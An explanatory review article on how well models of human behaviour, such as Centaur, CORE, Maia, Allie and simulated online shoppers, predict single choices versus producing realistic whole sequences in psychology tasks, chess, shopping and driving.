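In the horizon task, people play many short games with two slot machines. The computer dictates the first four choices of each game, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. With six choices left, trying the less familiar machine makes sense because the player has time to use what they learn. People averaged 52.78 points and Centaur 54.12, and a statistical test confirmed that the averages were within three points of each other. Centaur also explored about as much as people did.

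*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) found that choosing at random earns 50.0 points in this task. If both studies counted points the same way, a random player would also be within three points of the human average, so the result on exploration is better evidence than the result on reward.

In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded and others reason from a mental map. A player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. If the player finds treasure after a spaceship flies to the planet it rarely visits, one who repeats rewarded choices will pick the same spaceship again, while one with a map will pick the other, which usually flies to that planet. Centaur's free runs included both kinds of player and mixtures of the two.

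In the third task, the player predicts choices made either by people or by an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human choices but only 35% of the agent's. People showed the same pattern in the original study.

### The same model on three tasks, tested both ways

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on three tasks, using both a replay test and a free run for each. In the free runs, Centaur sampled each choice from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, gave the team feedback on how to use and evaluate it.

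The first test was the reversal task described earlier, in which two slot machines pay out 80% and 20% of the time and swap rates after 50 of the 100 rounds. Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did in the replay test, but Llama's free runs looked more like the recorded ones. In Centaur's free runs, the preference for the first machine fell only slightly after the swap.

Centaur's average did not show that some individual runs were strange. In some of them, Centaur settled on the first machine after a few rounds and never switched. In others, it kept choosing each machine about half the time, as if the payouts made no difference.

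Namazova and colleagues generated the recorded choices in this task with a simple learning program rather than collecting them from people. After each round, the program moved its estimate of the chosen machine's value halfway towards the latest result, and then usually picked the machine with the higher estimate. They used only 32 simulated players and 32 free runs of each model. The experiment shows that Centaur could predict this learner better than Llama did and still behave less like it, but it doesn't measure how much Centaur's runs differ from those of people.

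The runs that never switched are still hard to explain away. With the settings Namazova and colleagues used, and with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, the learning program never picks either machine with a probability above 92%. Even if one machine paid out every time, the program would stay with it for 50 rounds in a row at most about 2% of the time, and in this task the first machine had mostly stopped paying.

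Meta had further trained the Llama in this comparison to follow instructions, whereas Centaur started from the version without that training. So Centaur's training on human choices may not be the whole reason it reversed less well.

The horizon task had real data from 31 people. In a replay test on six of them, Centaur did about as well as a simple learning model fitted to the other 25. In free runs, Centaur didn't respond to the number of remaining choices the way people do, and its choices didn't improve during a game as people's did. These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier free runs by Binz and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. A simulated player can match people's average reward and overall amount of exploration but still explore at the wrong moments.

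The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards by colour, shape or number and must work out which of these counts. The only feedback is whether to keep the current rule or switch, and the correct rule occasionally changes without warning. People typically make perseveration errors, where they keep a rule after negative feedback, and set-loss errors, where they drop a rule after positive feedback. Namazova and colleagues compared the models with 75 students, and Centaur made many more errors of both kinds than the students did.

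But Centaur had never trained on this task, and a specialised learning model fitted to 300 other students also beat it in the replay test. Centaur was weak at both prediction and simulation here, so the card task isn't an example of a model that predicts single actions well but generates inaccurate paths.

### How much comes from the participant's own history?

One possible reason for the stuck runs is that Centaur relies heavily on the participant's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and removed the instructions, option descriptions and feedback from the transcripts, leaving only the choices as a string of letters. In two of the four tasks, Centaur still predicted the next choice better than cognitive models that had all the information.

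In a free run, such a string would contain only the model's own choices, so a model that relies on it could get stuck repeating them, as in the copycat problem.

Liu and Ding didn't test any models running on their own, so the link is a guess. Centaur also predicted better with the full transcript than without it, so it uses the rest of the information too. A person's past choices are legitimate evidence of their habits, and a cognitive model with the same parameters for everyone can't take those habits into account.

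A model may not need training on human choices to get a good replay score. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave general language models a way to look up how the two-step task works. Without further training on the task, the models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

According to a news report in Science (2025), other critics found that when Centaur acts as a participant, it can recall far more digits than people can and responds with superhuman reaction times.

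### What Centaur's authors did next

Some of the researchers who built Centaur have since described its role more cautiously. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), including Binz, still say that models like Centaur can generate data "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but warn that such models may use shortcuts or drift towards an average participant. They recommend using simulated data to come up with hypotheses, checking the simulator continually against real people, and replacing it with a smaller, specialised one where necessary.

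*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that shows how this can work. The team, which includes researchers who worked on Centaur and on the critique by Namazova and colleagues, used Centaur in place of people in a program that searches for psychological theories. In 50 experiments, simulated participants chose between two products with ratings on up to five features. The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with people. The better theory's predictions of how many people would choose a given product were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The better of the two textbook theories that the search started from was off by about 33 points, and theories that the same program had developed from the human data were off by about 13.

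The participants in these experiments got no feedback, and none of their choices affected later ones. The paper gives this as one reason for Centaur's success, since the known differences between Centaur and people involve sequences of choices. The paper therefore supports using Centaur to predict separate choices, but accepts that accurate predictions of single choices do not yield accurate decision paths.

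*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) deals with free runs more directly. Its new model, CORE, has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur. It has several memory layers, each of which stores what it failed to predict and forgets at a rate that depends on the context. CORE predicted new participants better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although CORE had trained on all 62 and Centaur may not have.

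Binz and Schulz then ran CORE as a participant and checked for 67 effects that the original papers reported. It reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 on exploration and 10 of the 11 on learning from rewards. Some of the misses, such as spotting ungrammatical sentences, need knowledge that CORE couldn't get from its training data. Others concern learning within a session. For example, CORE's runs didn't show that people learn two sorting rules better if they practise them one at a time. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the right direction, so its size could still be quite wrong.

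CORE is the best evidence so far that a model of laboratory participants can produce realistic behaviour on its own. The same paper also shows that a model can predict individual choices well without doing so. A version of CORE with only one layer of memory predicted the held-out choices better than Centaur, with a total log loss of about 361,000 compared with 389,000. But it reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects, and it lost most of those that require learning during the experiment.

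### Predicting people and playing well

Hou tested seven small open models on prediction and free runs, using the same horizon and card-sorting data as Namazova and colleagues. One is Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur. Four others, including Nox, are "System One" models, which pick from a list of options in one step without writing any reasoning. The table shows log loss in the replay test and success in the free runs.

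| Model | Horizon: log loss | Horizon: average points | Cards: log loss | Cards: correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nox | 0.408 | 56.2 | 1.552 | 32.1% |
| Minitaur | 0.409 | 53.9 | 1.344 | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.503 | 52.9 | 1.431 | 31.4% |
| Intern-Decision | 0.518 | 54.9 | 1.378 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.661 | 52.2 | 1.968 | 25.2% |
| Laya | 0.702 | 51.0 | 1.462 | 25.5% |
| CLM | 1.161 | 49.8 | 2.368 | 25.7% |
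| Random choice | 0.693 | 50.0 | 1.386 | 25.0% |
| Cognitive model fitted to people | 0.400 | 54.6 | 0.840 | 48.9% |

In the horizon task, the models that predict people better also tend to earn more. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. In the card task it is only 0.39. Nox sorts the most cards correctly but predicts people worse than random choice does, while Minitaur predicts them best and comes third in sorting. (With seven models, these correlations are rough.)

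The models' ranking also depends on how they turn probabilities into actions. If every model always takes its most probable action, Minitaur ranks first in sorting too, with 34.3% correct. But it also makes perseveration errors on 48% of trials, compared with 7% for people.

The main problem with using this benchmark to judge realism is that the free-run scores measure success, not likeness to people. In the horizon task, Nox picks the better machine 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the cognitive model fitted to people, so its higher reward may well make it less realistic. The students got 50% of the cards right, so a model with a perfect score would be as far from them as one that got everything wrong. Stronger models may already be scoring higher than the students. On a small set of 74 card choices, Claude models that reason before answering got 64% to 66% right.

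Hou also found that Minitaur got stuck in much the same way as Centaur. In a task where the better of two slot machines changes several times, Minitaur chose the same machine on all 800 trials. Its probability for that machine ranged from 56% to 93%, so sampling would have produced some switches. However, Centaur got stuck in the reversal task even with sampling.

### An effect too small for the average to show

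The most informative result in Hou's study comes from a replay test. At the first free choice of a horizon game, when people had seen one machine less often than the other, they picked the less familiar one 10 percentage points more often with six choices left than with one. Given the same histories, the eight models in this comparison predicted a change of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. The test had only six participants, but the shortfall was statistically clear for all eight models. Models with nearly the same log loss as the fitted cognitive model therefore missed most of the effect of the number of choices left.

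A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose people pick the less familiar machine 55% of the time when six choices remain and 45% when one remains, and a model predicts 50% in both cases. The model misses the effect completely, but its log loss at these choices is only 0.005 higher than a perfect model's. If long and short games are equally common, at most two in seven free choices are the first of a game, so the average log loss rises by less than 0.002. The gap between Nox and the fitted cognitive model is 0.008.

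The models failed here even though they saw only real histories, so compounding error can't be the cause. It probably isn't the main cause in Centaur's free runs of the horizon task either, because the computer dictates the first four choices and at most six follow. In tasks this short and controlled, a model running on its own can go wrong simply because it never learned the response that the task was designed to measure. Missing that response barely changes the average score, because the response affects few choices or changes them only slightly. Researchers can catch the omission with a free run, or by separately scoring the choices that the response affects.

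## Why do chess models that match human moves fail to match human games?

A chess game is a much longer test than most psychology experiments, since each player often makes 40 moves or more. People played over a billion games online in 2019, according to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, and the sites record every position and move, along with the time each move took. Move-matching accuracy measures how well a model predicts single moves, while playing strength is a path-level score because a game's result depends on all its moves.

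Chess sites express strength as a rating. The best-known system is Elo, and Lichess, the free site that supplies the data for most of this research, uses a descendant of it. Ratings go up after a win and down after a loss, and they change more when the result is a surprise. In the Elo system, the gap d between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

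expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, and a player rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg studied Lichess, the average rating was 1525, and 10% of players were rated above 2000. A model that imitates 1500-rated players should earn a rating of about 1500 if it plays many games.

A weakened chess program can win as often as an average player and still make quite different moves. The usual way to weaken a program is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, with different limits. These versions matched human moves only 33% to 41% of the time, and the strongest ones were the best at predicting even fairly weak players.

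### From Maia to Maia-3

The original Maia was nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. Each network predicted moves most accurately for players near its own band, and the highest accuracy was 52.9%. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Its accuracy averaged 53.25% over three skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks tested.

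These percentages come from different positions, so they aren't fully comparable. Monroe and colleagues report results for several models on one shared set of positions, where the original Maia scores 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%.

Some of the improvement probably comes from showing the model earlier positions, because a person's recent moves can reveal a plan. Tang and colleagues left out the history because they thought it had little effect on people, and in theory the current position contains almost everything a player needs to find the best move. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it saw the last seven positions as well as the current one, but going back 31 positions brought no further gain. *Otter* (2026) reports an even larger effect for another chess model, whose accuracy rose from 47.6% with the position alone to 55.2% with the history and the players' clock times.

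If its errors were independent, Maia-3 would predict all 40 of a player's moves about twice in ten billion attempts, but people don't reproduce each other's games either. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that most positions between about move 16 and the endgame occurred only once in their collection of Lichess games. A better test is whether a model plays as well as the players it imitates, and some models have played better than those players while others have played worse.

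### Too strong: a committee of players

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version of Maia plays above the level of its training games. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Suppose three equally strong players each have one weakness. One overlooks knight forks, one overlooks pins, and one misplays rook endings. If these three situations are equally common, each player makes a mistake a third of the time. But in every situation, two of the three find the right move, so a model trained on all their games gives that move a probability of 67% and never makes a mistake if it always plays its most probable move.

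As with the simulated shoppers, sampling would give the right number of mistakes but a lower replay score.

Mistakes that most players share don't average out. If two of the three players fall for the same trap, the model that plays its most probable move falls for it every time. Maia predicts many human mistakes. Even when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time.

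A setting called temperature, written τ, allows a compromise between sampling and always playing the most probable move. A common version raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 67% and 33% become 80% and 20%, and at τ = 0.1, the more probable move gets 99.9%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved under what conditions a lower temperature lets a model outperform everyone it learned from. In their setting, several experts answer the same questions, each answer earns a reward, and the model has unlimited data.

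- At τ = 1, the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than that of the best expert.
- At a low enough temperature, the model beats the best expert if, and only if, always giving the most probable answer would do so.
- This happens, for example, when a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes slips at random. It also happens when each expert is reliable on different questions and guesses on the rest, much like the three chess players.

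Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three models on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not outperform the players in its training data. The researchers suggest that stronger players' games vary less, so there are fewer individual mistakes to average out. In common positions, moves were indeed less varied in the data with the higher rating limits.

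Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a few positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

The theorem is about separate questions, so we can't use it to predict how strong a model will be over a whole game. Sampling each move from the average of many players can also mix up their plans, so the combined play could be worse than the average player's.

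### Too weak: Allie against strong players

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested whole games. They trained their model, Allie, on 91 million Lichess games in which each player usually had three to five minutes in total. It uses both players' ratings and the moves so far to predict the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

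Four versions of Allie and the original Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The researchers grouped the opponents into bands of 200 rating points and calculated each program's performance rating in each band. A program that scores 50% gets a performance rating equal to its opponents' average rating, and one that scores 75% gets a rating 193 points higher. If a program is meant to be as strong as its opponents, the gap between its performance rating and their average rating should be close to zero.

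| Program | How it chooses a move | Average gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Uses the version closest to the opponent's rating | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | Samples from its predicted probabilities | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most probable move | Always imitates a 2500-rated player | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
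| Allie, fixed search | Looks ahead equally at every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | Looks ahead more where people would think longer | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling worked well against weak players but scored only 11% against players rated above 2400. With adaptive search, Allie played at about the level of its 2500-rated opponents. It was slightly too strong for the weakest players, performing at a rating of 1196 against opponents rated 1100.

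Yet search hardly changed the replay score. Allie's most probable move matched the person's 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with either kind of search. (The version that sampled its moves in the games would match less often than 55.7%.)

The evidence is mixed on whether the strongest version of Maia, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays worse than the players it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, agree that the weakest versions outperform the players they imitate. But they estimate from Maia's Lichess ratings that the strongest version is hundreds of points weaker than its players, except in very fast games. In the Allie study, that version was the closest match for 2500-rated opponents and performed at 2138, above its training level. Different opponents and time limits may explain some of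 the disagreement.

### How Allie looks ahead

Allie uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game before choosing a move. Each exploration has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow promising moves for both sides until reaching a position that the search hasn't seen before.
2. Estimate who would win from there.
3. Use that estimate to update the average result of every move along the way.

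At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N/(1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated result of move a so far, and p(a) is the probability the human model gives it. N is the number of explorations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is how many of them tried move a. The constant c sets how much weight the human model's probabilities get. The second term shrinks as the search keeps trying a move, so the search tries a natural-looking move often at first, but less often if the results are bad. A short search spends little time on a move that people almost never play, even if it is the best move.

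This keeps the search close to human play. Jacob and colleagues explain that the search approximately maximises the expected result minus a penalty for diverging from the human model. A large c makes the penalty large, so the program plays much as it would without search.

The adaptive version sets the number of explorations in proportion to the predicted thinking time. It averages 50 per move, while conventional programs examine tens of thousands to millions of positions. Allie's estimates of who will win also come only from human games, not from a stronger chess program.

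### How a tiny change in accuracy can change results

A difference of 0.2 percentage points is about one more matched move in 500. But search can change many moves and leave move-matching accuracy almost the same if it gains about as many matches as it loses. This measure also gives every move equal weight, even though a single blunder can decide a game.

When a program samples its moves, some of its blunders don't affect its accuracy score. Suppose a strong player has a 0.2% chance of a losing blunder on each move, and a model has a 2% chance. Suppose also that the model's most probable move is always sound, and its other probabilities are correct relative to one another. The extra blunders don't change its move-matching accuracy, and they raise its log loss by only 0.014. But over 40 moves, the model makes at least one losing blunder in 55% of games, compared with 8% for the player.

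Allie's results suggest that unlikely blunders are only part of the problem. Against 2500-rated players, always playing the most probable move raised its performance from 2136 to 2260. Adaptive search raised it to 2528, so most of the improvement seems to require looking ahead. Good players calculate, and a network that picks a move in one step may be unable to reproduce the result, however many games it trains on.

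It also matters where the program looks ahead. Fixed and adaptive search used the same average amount of computation and matched human moves equally often, but their performance against 2500-rated players differed by 210 points. If the games had been spread evenly, each program would have played about 190 in each rating band, enough that chance could easily explain a gap of 20 or 30 points but probably not one of 210. The highest band may have had fewer games, though, because few people are that strong.

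An average over all players also hides that adaptive search matched moves better than the plain model only for players rated about 2300 and above.

### When search makes predictions more human

In the first Maia study, letting Maia search just ten continuations reduced its move-matching accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues instead improved accuracy slightly by adjusting how closely the search stayed to the human model. With 50 explorations and the best setting for each rating level, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for 1100-rated players, from 52.4% to 52.9% for 1500-rated players and from 53.2% to 54.3% for 1900-rated players. When they gave the human model too little weight, accuracy for the 1100-rated players fell to 47.4%.

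So stronger players seem to behave more like a program that looks ahead. With some search settings, Maia won more than 90% of games against the version without search and still predicted people better. But search can easily make predictions less accurate if it isn't tuned for them. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), adding 100 explorations to versions of Maia-2 trained on particular players cut move-matching accuracy by 18.7% on average, probably because the search considered a wider range of moves.

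*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines human predictions and search differently. Stockfish scores the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely, and a small network trained on human games determines how much those scores change Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, log loss improved by only about half a percent.

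Adding Stockfish's scores improved predictions where we would expect if strong players calculate. When the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a clear mistake and the person found Stockfish's best move instead, the scores reduced log loss by 41%. But when the person played any move other than Stockfish's best, the scores made predictions about 4% worse.

Carlson found a similar pattern in Go, where search improved predictions for professionals but not for strong amateurs. The effect was about as large for games from 2014 and 2015 as for games from 2025, so the main explanation is unlikely to be that professionals memorised the moves of modern Go programs.

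Chess programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least 76% of the raw data Carlson collected on players rated above 3000. If they had not been removed, a model of elite human play would mostly have imitated computers.

Models also become unreliable when told to imitate very high or very low ratings. Maia-3's training grouped all players rated above 2600 together, so it had little chance to learn how a 2700-rated player differs from a 3200-rated one. *UniMaia* partly reverts to stronger play when told to imitate ratings far below those in its training data, probably because it builds on a network from a strong chess program.

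### Do the games look human?

Even a model with exactly the right rating could play unlike a person. In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) asked 24 chess players to guess whether they were playing a human or a computer. Each player faced four opponents, twice each.

| Opponent | Games in which players thought it was human |
|---|---|
| A human | 34 of 48 |
| Maia, 1100 version | 33 of 48 |
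| Stockfish, weakened | 18 of 48 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 of 48 |

Maia did about as well as the real person at passing for human, which is some of the best evidence that its games look human. But the test was small and made Maia's task easier. The games started from positions at move 10, and every opponent took ten seconds per move, so participants couldn't use timing to identify Maia. Maia and the human opponent were also weaker than most of the participants, who may simply have assumed that only the weak opponents were human.

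People who played Allie reported problems that its scores on recorded games don't show. Many said it tended to blunder late in the game, although its predictions of human moves become more accurate as games progress. Allie resigned in 86% of the recorded positions where a person did, but two opponents complained that it kept playing in lost positions, while another praised the timing of its resignations. All the players knew they were facing a program, which may have affected their judgement, and Zhang, Jacob and colleagues recommend a proper Turing test.

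Distribution shift could explain some of these complaints. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which is unrelated to the psychology model Centaur, tested Maia in unfamiliar positions by pairing it with Leela, a much stronger program, and choosing randomly between their moves in games against Stockfish. Maia still showed most of the human habits the study looked for, such as a preference for captures and checks, but it lacked people's usual reluctance to move pieces backwards.

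Maia-3 and Matilda have better replay scores than Allie, but those scores don't measure what rating either model would earn against people. A rating also wouldn't show whether a model plays like a human, because one player rated 1500 may make small errors throughout the game while another plays well until a sudden blunder. To tell whether a model resembles either player, researchers would need to compare complete games, including how often one blunder follows another and how long each side plays on in a lost position.

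## Does a better one-step score mean more realistic whole paths?

Models with better one-step scores tend to produce more realistic paths, but the correlation is too weak to use for choosing between two reasonably good models. The clearest evidence comes from studies that score several models both in a replay test and in free runs.

### Predicting shoppers' next actions

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, measured how well language models predict what shoppers do on Amazon, using 31,865 sessions by 3,526 people. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the type of action, its target and any text the shopper typed. DeepSeek-R1, the best model that worked from instructions alone, got 11.86% of actions right. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 4.25%. Training it further on recorded sessions raised its accuracy to 16.67%, and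 to 17.26% when the training data also included a reason for each action, invented by another language model.

Training also brought the mix of predicted actions closer to that of real shoppers. Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, often to fix a typo or change a keyword. The untrained models rarely revised a search, used filters too much and bought too often. After one shopper searched for "tee conector", the trained model correctly predicted a search for "tee connector", while Claude predicted a click on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that the untrained models bought too often because developers reward models for completing tasks.

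These are all replay results. Even for the score on how sessions end, the model is given the real session up to its last step and predicts whether the person buys or leaves. That score is an F1, which combines the share of the model's predicted purchases that were real with the share of real purchases it predicted. DeepSeek-R1 had the best F1 of the untrained models, at 20%. But about 14% of all sessions ended in a purchase, so always predicting a purchase would score about 24% on typical sessions.

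Next-action accuracy and the purchase score didn't always improve together. Training a small Llama model on recordings without reasons raised its next-action accuracy from 2.93% to 9.31% but lowered its purchase score from 8.60% to 4.73%.

### Nine simulated shoppers, scored both ways

Zhao and colleagues compared nine simulators in replay tests and free runs, using their recorded sessions and their rebuilt shop. All nine ran on the same small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, so differences in their results come from the methods. RecAgent, Agent4Rec and SimUSER work from instructions, a shopper profile and a memory of past events. Shop-R1, Customer-R1 and AlignUSER also train on recorded sessions. STA, A/B Agent and OPTD see screenshots of the shop. OPTD is Zhao and colleagues' own method, and it trains partly on responses that the simulator generates itself.

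The benchmark has five levels:

- Level 0 is the share of outputs that the shop can carry out, such as a click on a product that is on the screen.
- Level 1 is the replay test. It includes next-action accuracy and an F1 score for the type of action alone.
- Level 2 compares free runs with real sessions on average length and on the first decision after opening a product page.
- Level 3 makes the comparison within groups of similar shoppers, on eight features such as the prices of the products and how much shoppers look at before deciding. A perfect match scores 1.
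- Level 4 covers results: clicks per action on the main feed, add-to-cart actions per click, and the shares of sessions that end in each of the four outcomes.

For the decisions on product pages and the final outcomes, Zhao and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of real decisions, Q that of simulated ones, and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

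where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it stays finite when a simulator never does something that people do.

The table shows the results for single sessions, which had a median length of 14 actions. Only the accuracy column comes from the replay test.

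| Simulator | Next-action accuracy | Divergence of decisions | Error in average length (actions) | Match within groups | Divergence of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32.0% | 0.016 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 0.195 | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| STA | 29.0% | 0.025 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| AlignUSER | 25.0% | 0.197 | 6.5 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Shop-R1 | 19.0% | 0.158 | 3.7 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
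| SimUSER | 16.8% | 0.114 | 9.3 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| RecAgent | 15.1% | 0.293 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Agent4Rec | 12.2% | 0.205 | 6.1 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| A/B Agent | 1.6% | 0.670 | 9.7 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Customer-R1 predicts the next action slightly better than STA, but its decisions on product pages diverge from real shoppers' decisions about eight times as much as STA's do. To see the size of this gap, suppose shoppers had only two options and real shoppers went back to the list 60% of the time. A simulator that went back about 42% of the time would have STA's divergence, and one that went back about 12% of the time would have Customer-R1's.

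One possible reason is that Customer-R1 sees the shopper's profile and recent purchases, which may help it guess which product the person will click. A correct guess raises its score for accuracy but not for the mix of decisions. Its lead in accuracy also disappears when the test covers several visits by the same person, where it gets 19.0% of actions right and STA gets 29.2%.

SimUSER predicts only one action in six correctly, yet its outcomes are closer to real ones than those of any simulator except OPTD. Its average session length is off by more than nine actions. Its sessions are probably too short, because a session that reaches the limit of 31 actions counts as a separate outcome, and SimUSER's outcomes diverge too little from real ones for more than about one session in eight to end that way. It seems to produce roughly the right number of buyers without the browsing that comes before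 a purchase.

RecAgent ranks third on outcomes, but it adds items to the cart more than once per click, while real shoppers do so about three times per ten clicks. The outcome measure doesn't capture this difference because a session with ten cart additions gets the same label as a session with one.

OPTD is best in every column, though, and across all nine simulators the rank correlation between next-action accuracy and each of the other columns is between 0.52 and 0.78. Much of that correlation comes from OPTD and from A/B Agent, which produced a valid action only 41% of the time in the replay test. Among the other seven, the correlation is about 0.5 for decisions and session length, 0.2 for the match within groups, and zero for outcomes. These numbers are rough with so few simulators, but they suggest that next-action accuracy can identify a very bad simulator and is of little use for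 predicting which of the middling ones will get outcomes right.

Zhao and colleagues also showed people pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. For OPTD, the best simulator, people correctly picked the simulated session 38.7% of the time, wrongly picked the real one 26.3% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. When they chose, they were right about 60% of the time, so even OPTD's sessions are somewhat recognisable.

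### Comparison with a real experiment

Shops often want a simulator to predict how customers would respond to a change. They normally find out with an A/B test, which shows some customers one version of the site and others a different one. The platform had already run such a test on two ways of ranking products. Zhao and colleagues repeated it with 5,000 simulated shoppers per ranking method and divided the simulated difference in click rates by the real one, so a perfect simulator would score 1.

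| Simulator | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, no shopping training | 2.154 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no shopping training | 1.576 |
| OPTD | 0.713 |
| STA | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, no shopping training | 0.004 |

Every simulator favoured the right ranking method, although an effect 0.004 times the size of the real one is practically zero. The size of the effect matters if the shop has to decide whether an improvement is worth its cost. OPTD would understate the improvement by about 30%, and GPT-6 Luna would make it look more than twice as large as it was.

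Among the five simulators with shopping training, the smaller the error in session length, the closer the simulator came to the real effect. Simulators with a better match within groups also always came closer. Ranking by next-action accuracy gives nearly the same order, but swaps Customer-R1 with STA and AlignUSER with Shop-R1. This is weak evidence for the free-run measures, because it comes from five simulators and one experiment.

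AlignUSER did much better in a study by its own developers. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *AlignUSER*, compared it with three of the same simulators on a smaller collection of shopping sessions, where the replay and session-level scores agreed:

| Simulator | Next-action accuracy | Pages per session (people: 5.3) | Error in purchase rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignUSER | 51.5% | 5.1 | 2.5 |
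| SimUSER | 24.2% | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Agent4Rec | 23.1% | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| RecAgent | 22.7% | 3.5 | 16.3 |

Bougie and colleagues also simulated 55 past A/B tests from a food platform, and AlignUSER's results correlated better with the real ones than the other three did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with its tiny effect in the test by Zhao and colleagues, because the correlation was a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the results. A simulator could shrink every difference to a fiftieth of its true size and still rank all the options perfectly. The two studies also used different language models, shops and measures of customer response.

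### Driving: from steering errors to simulated traffic

Driving researchers compared the two kinds of score much earlier. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer through a simulated town using camera images. The demonstrations came from a program with perfect information about the roads and traffic, so the study is about good driving rather than human driving.

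The researchers measured each model's average squared steering error on recorded drives, then let it drive by itself to a series of destinations. In a town that was not in the training data, the absolute correlation between steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. That figure excludes the half of the models with the largest errors.

Two of the models had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip. The second model could drive straight for a while, but usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error during one turn hardly changes an average over a whole drive.

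Codevilla and colleagues found that a better replay test could match driving performance much more closely. When they added images from cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, these resemble what a car sees after it has veered off course. With only the forward camera, scoring whether the model chose correctly between left, right and straight ahead gave a correlation of 0.65. Adding up the steering errors over several consecutive steps didn't help.

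*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) shows even more clearly that the two scores can change independently. It used nuPlan, a benchmark with both recorded and interactive tests, to compare programs that plan a car's path. A planner with hand-written rules did well in the interactive test, while models that had learned to forecast the recorded driver's path did poorly. Adding a learned forecaster to the rule-based planner improved its match with the recordings, but the car drove exactly as before. The improvement must therefore have been in parts of the planned path that the car never followed, because it made a new plan before reaching them. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it as unclear whether scores on recorded data reflect how well a model drives on the road.

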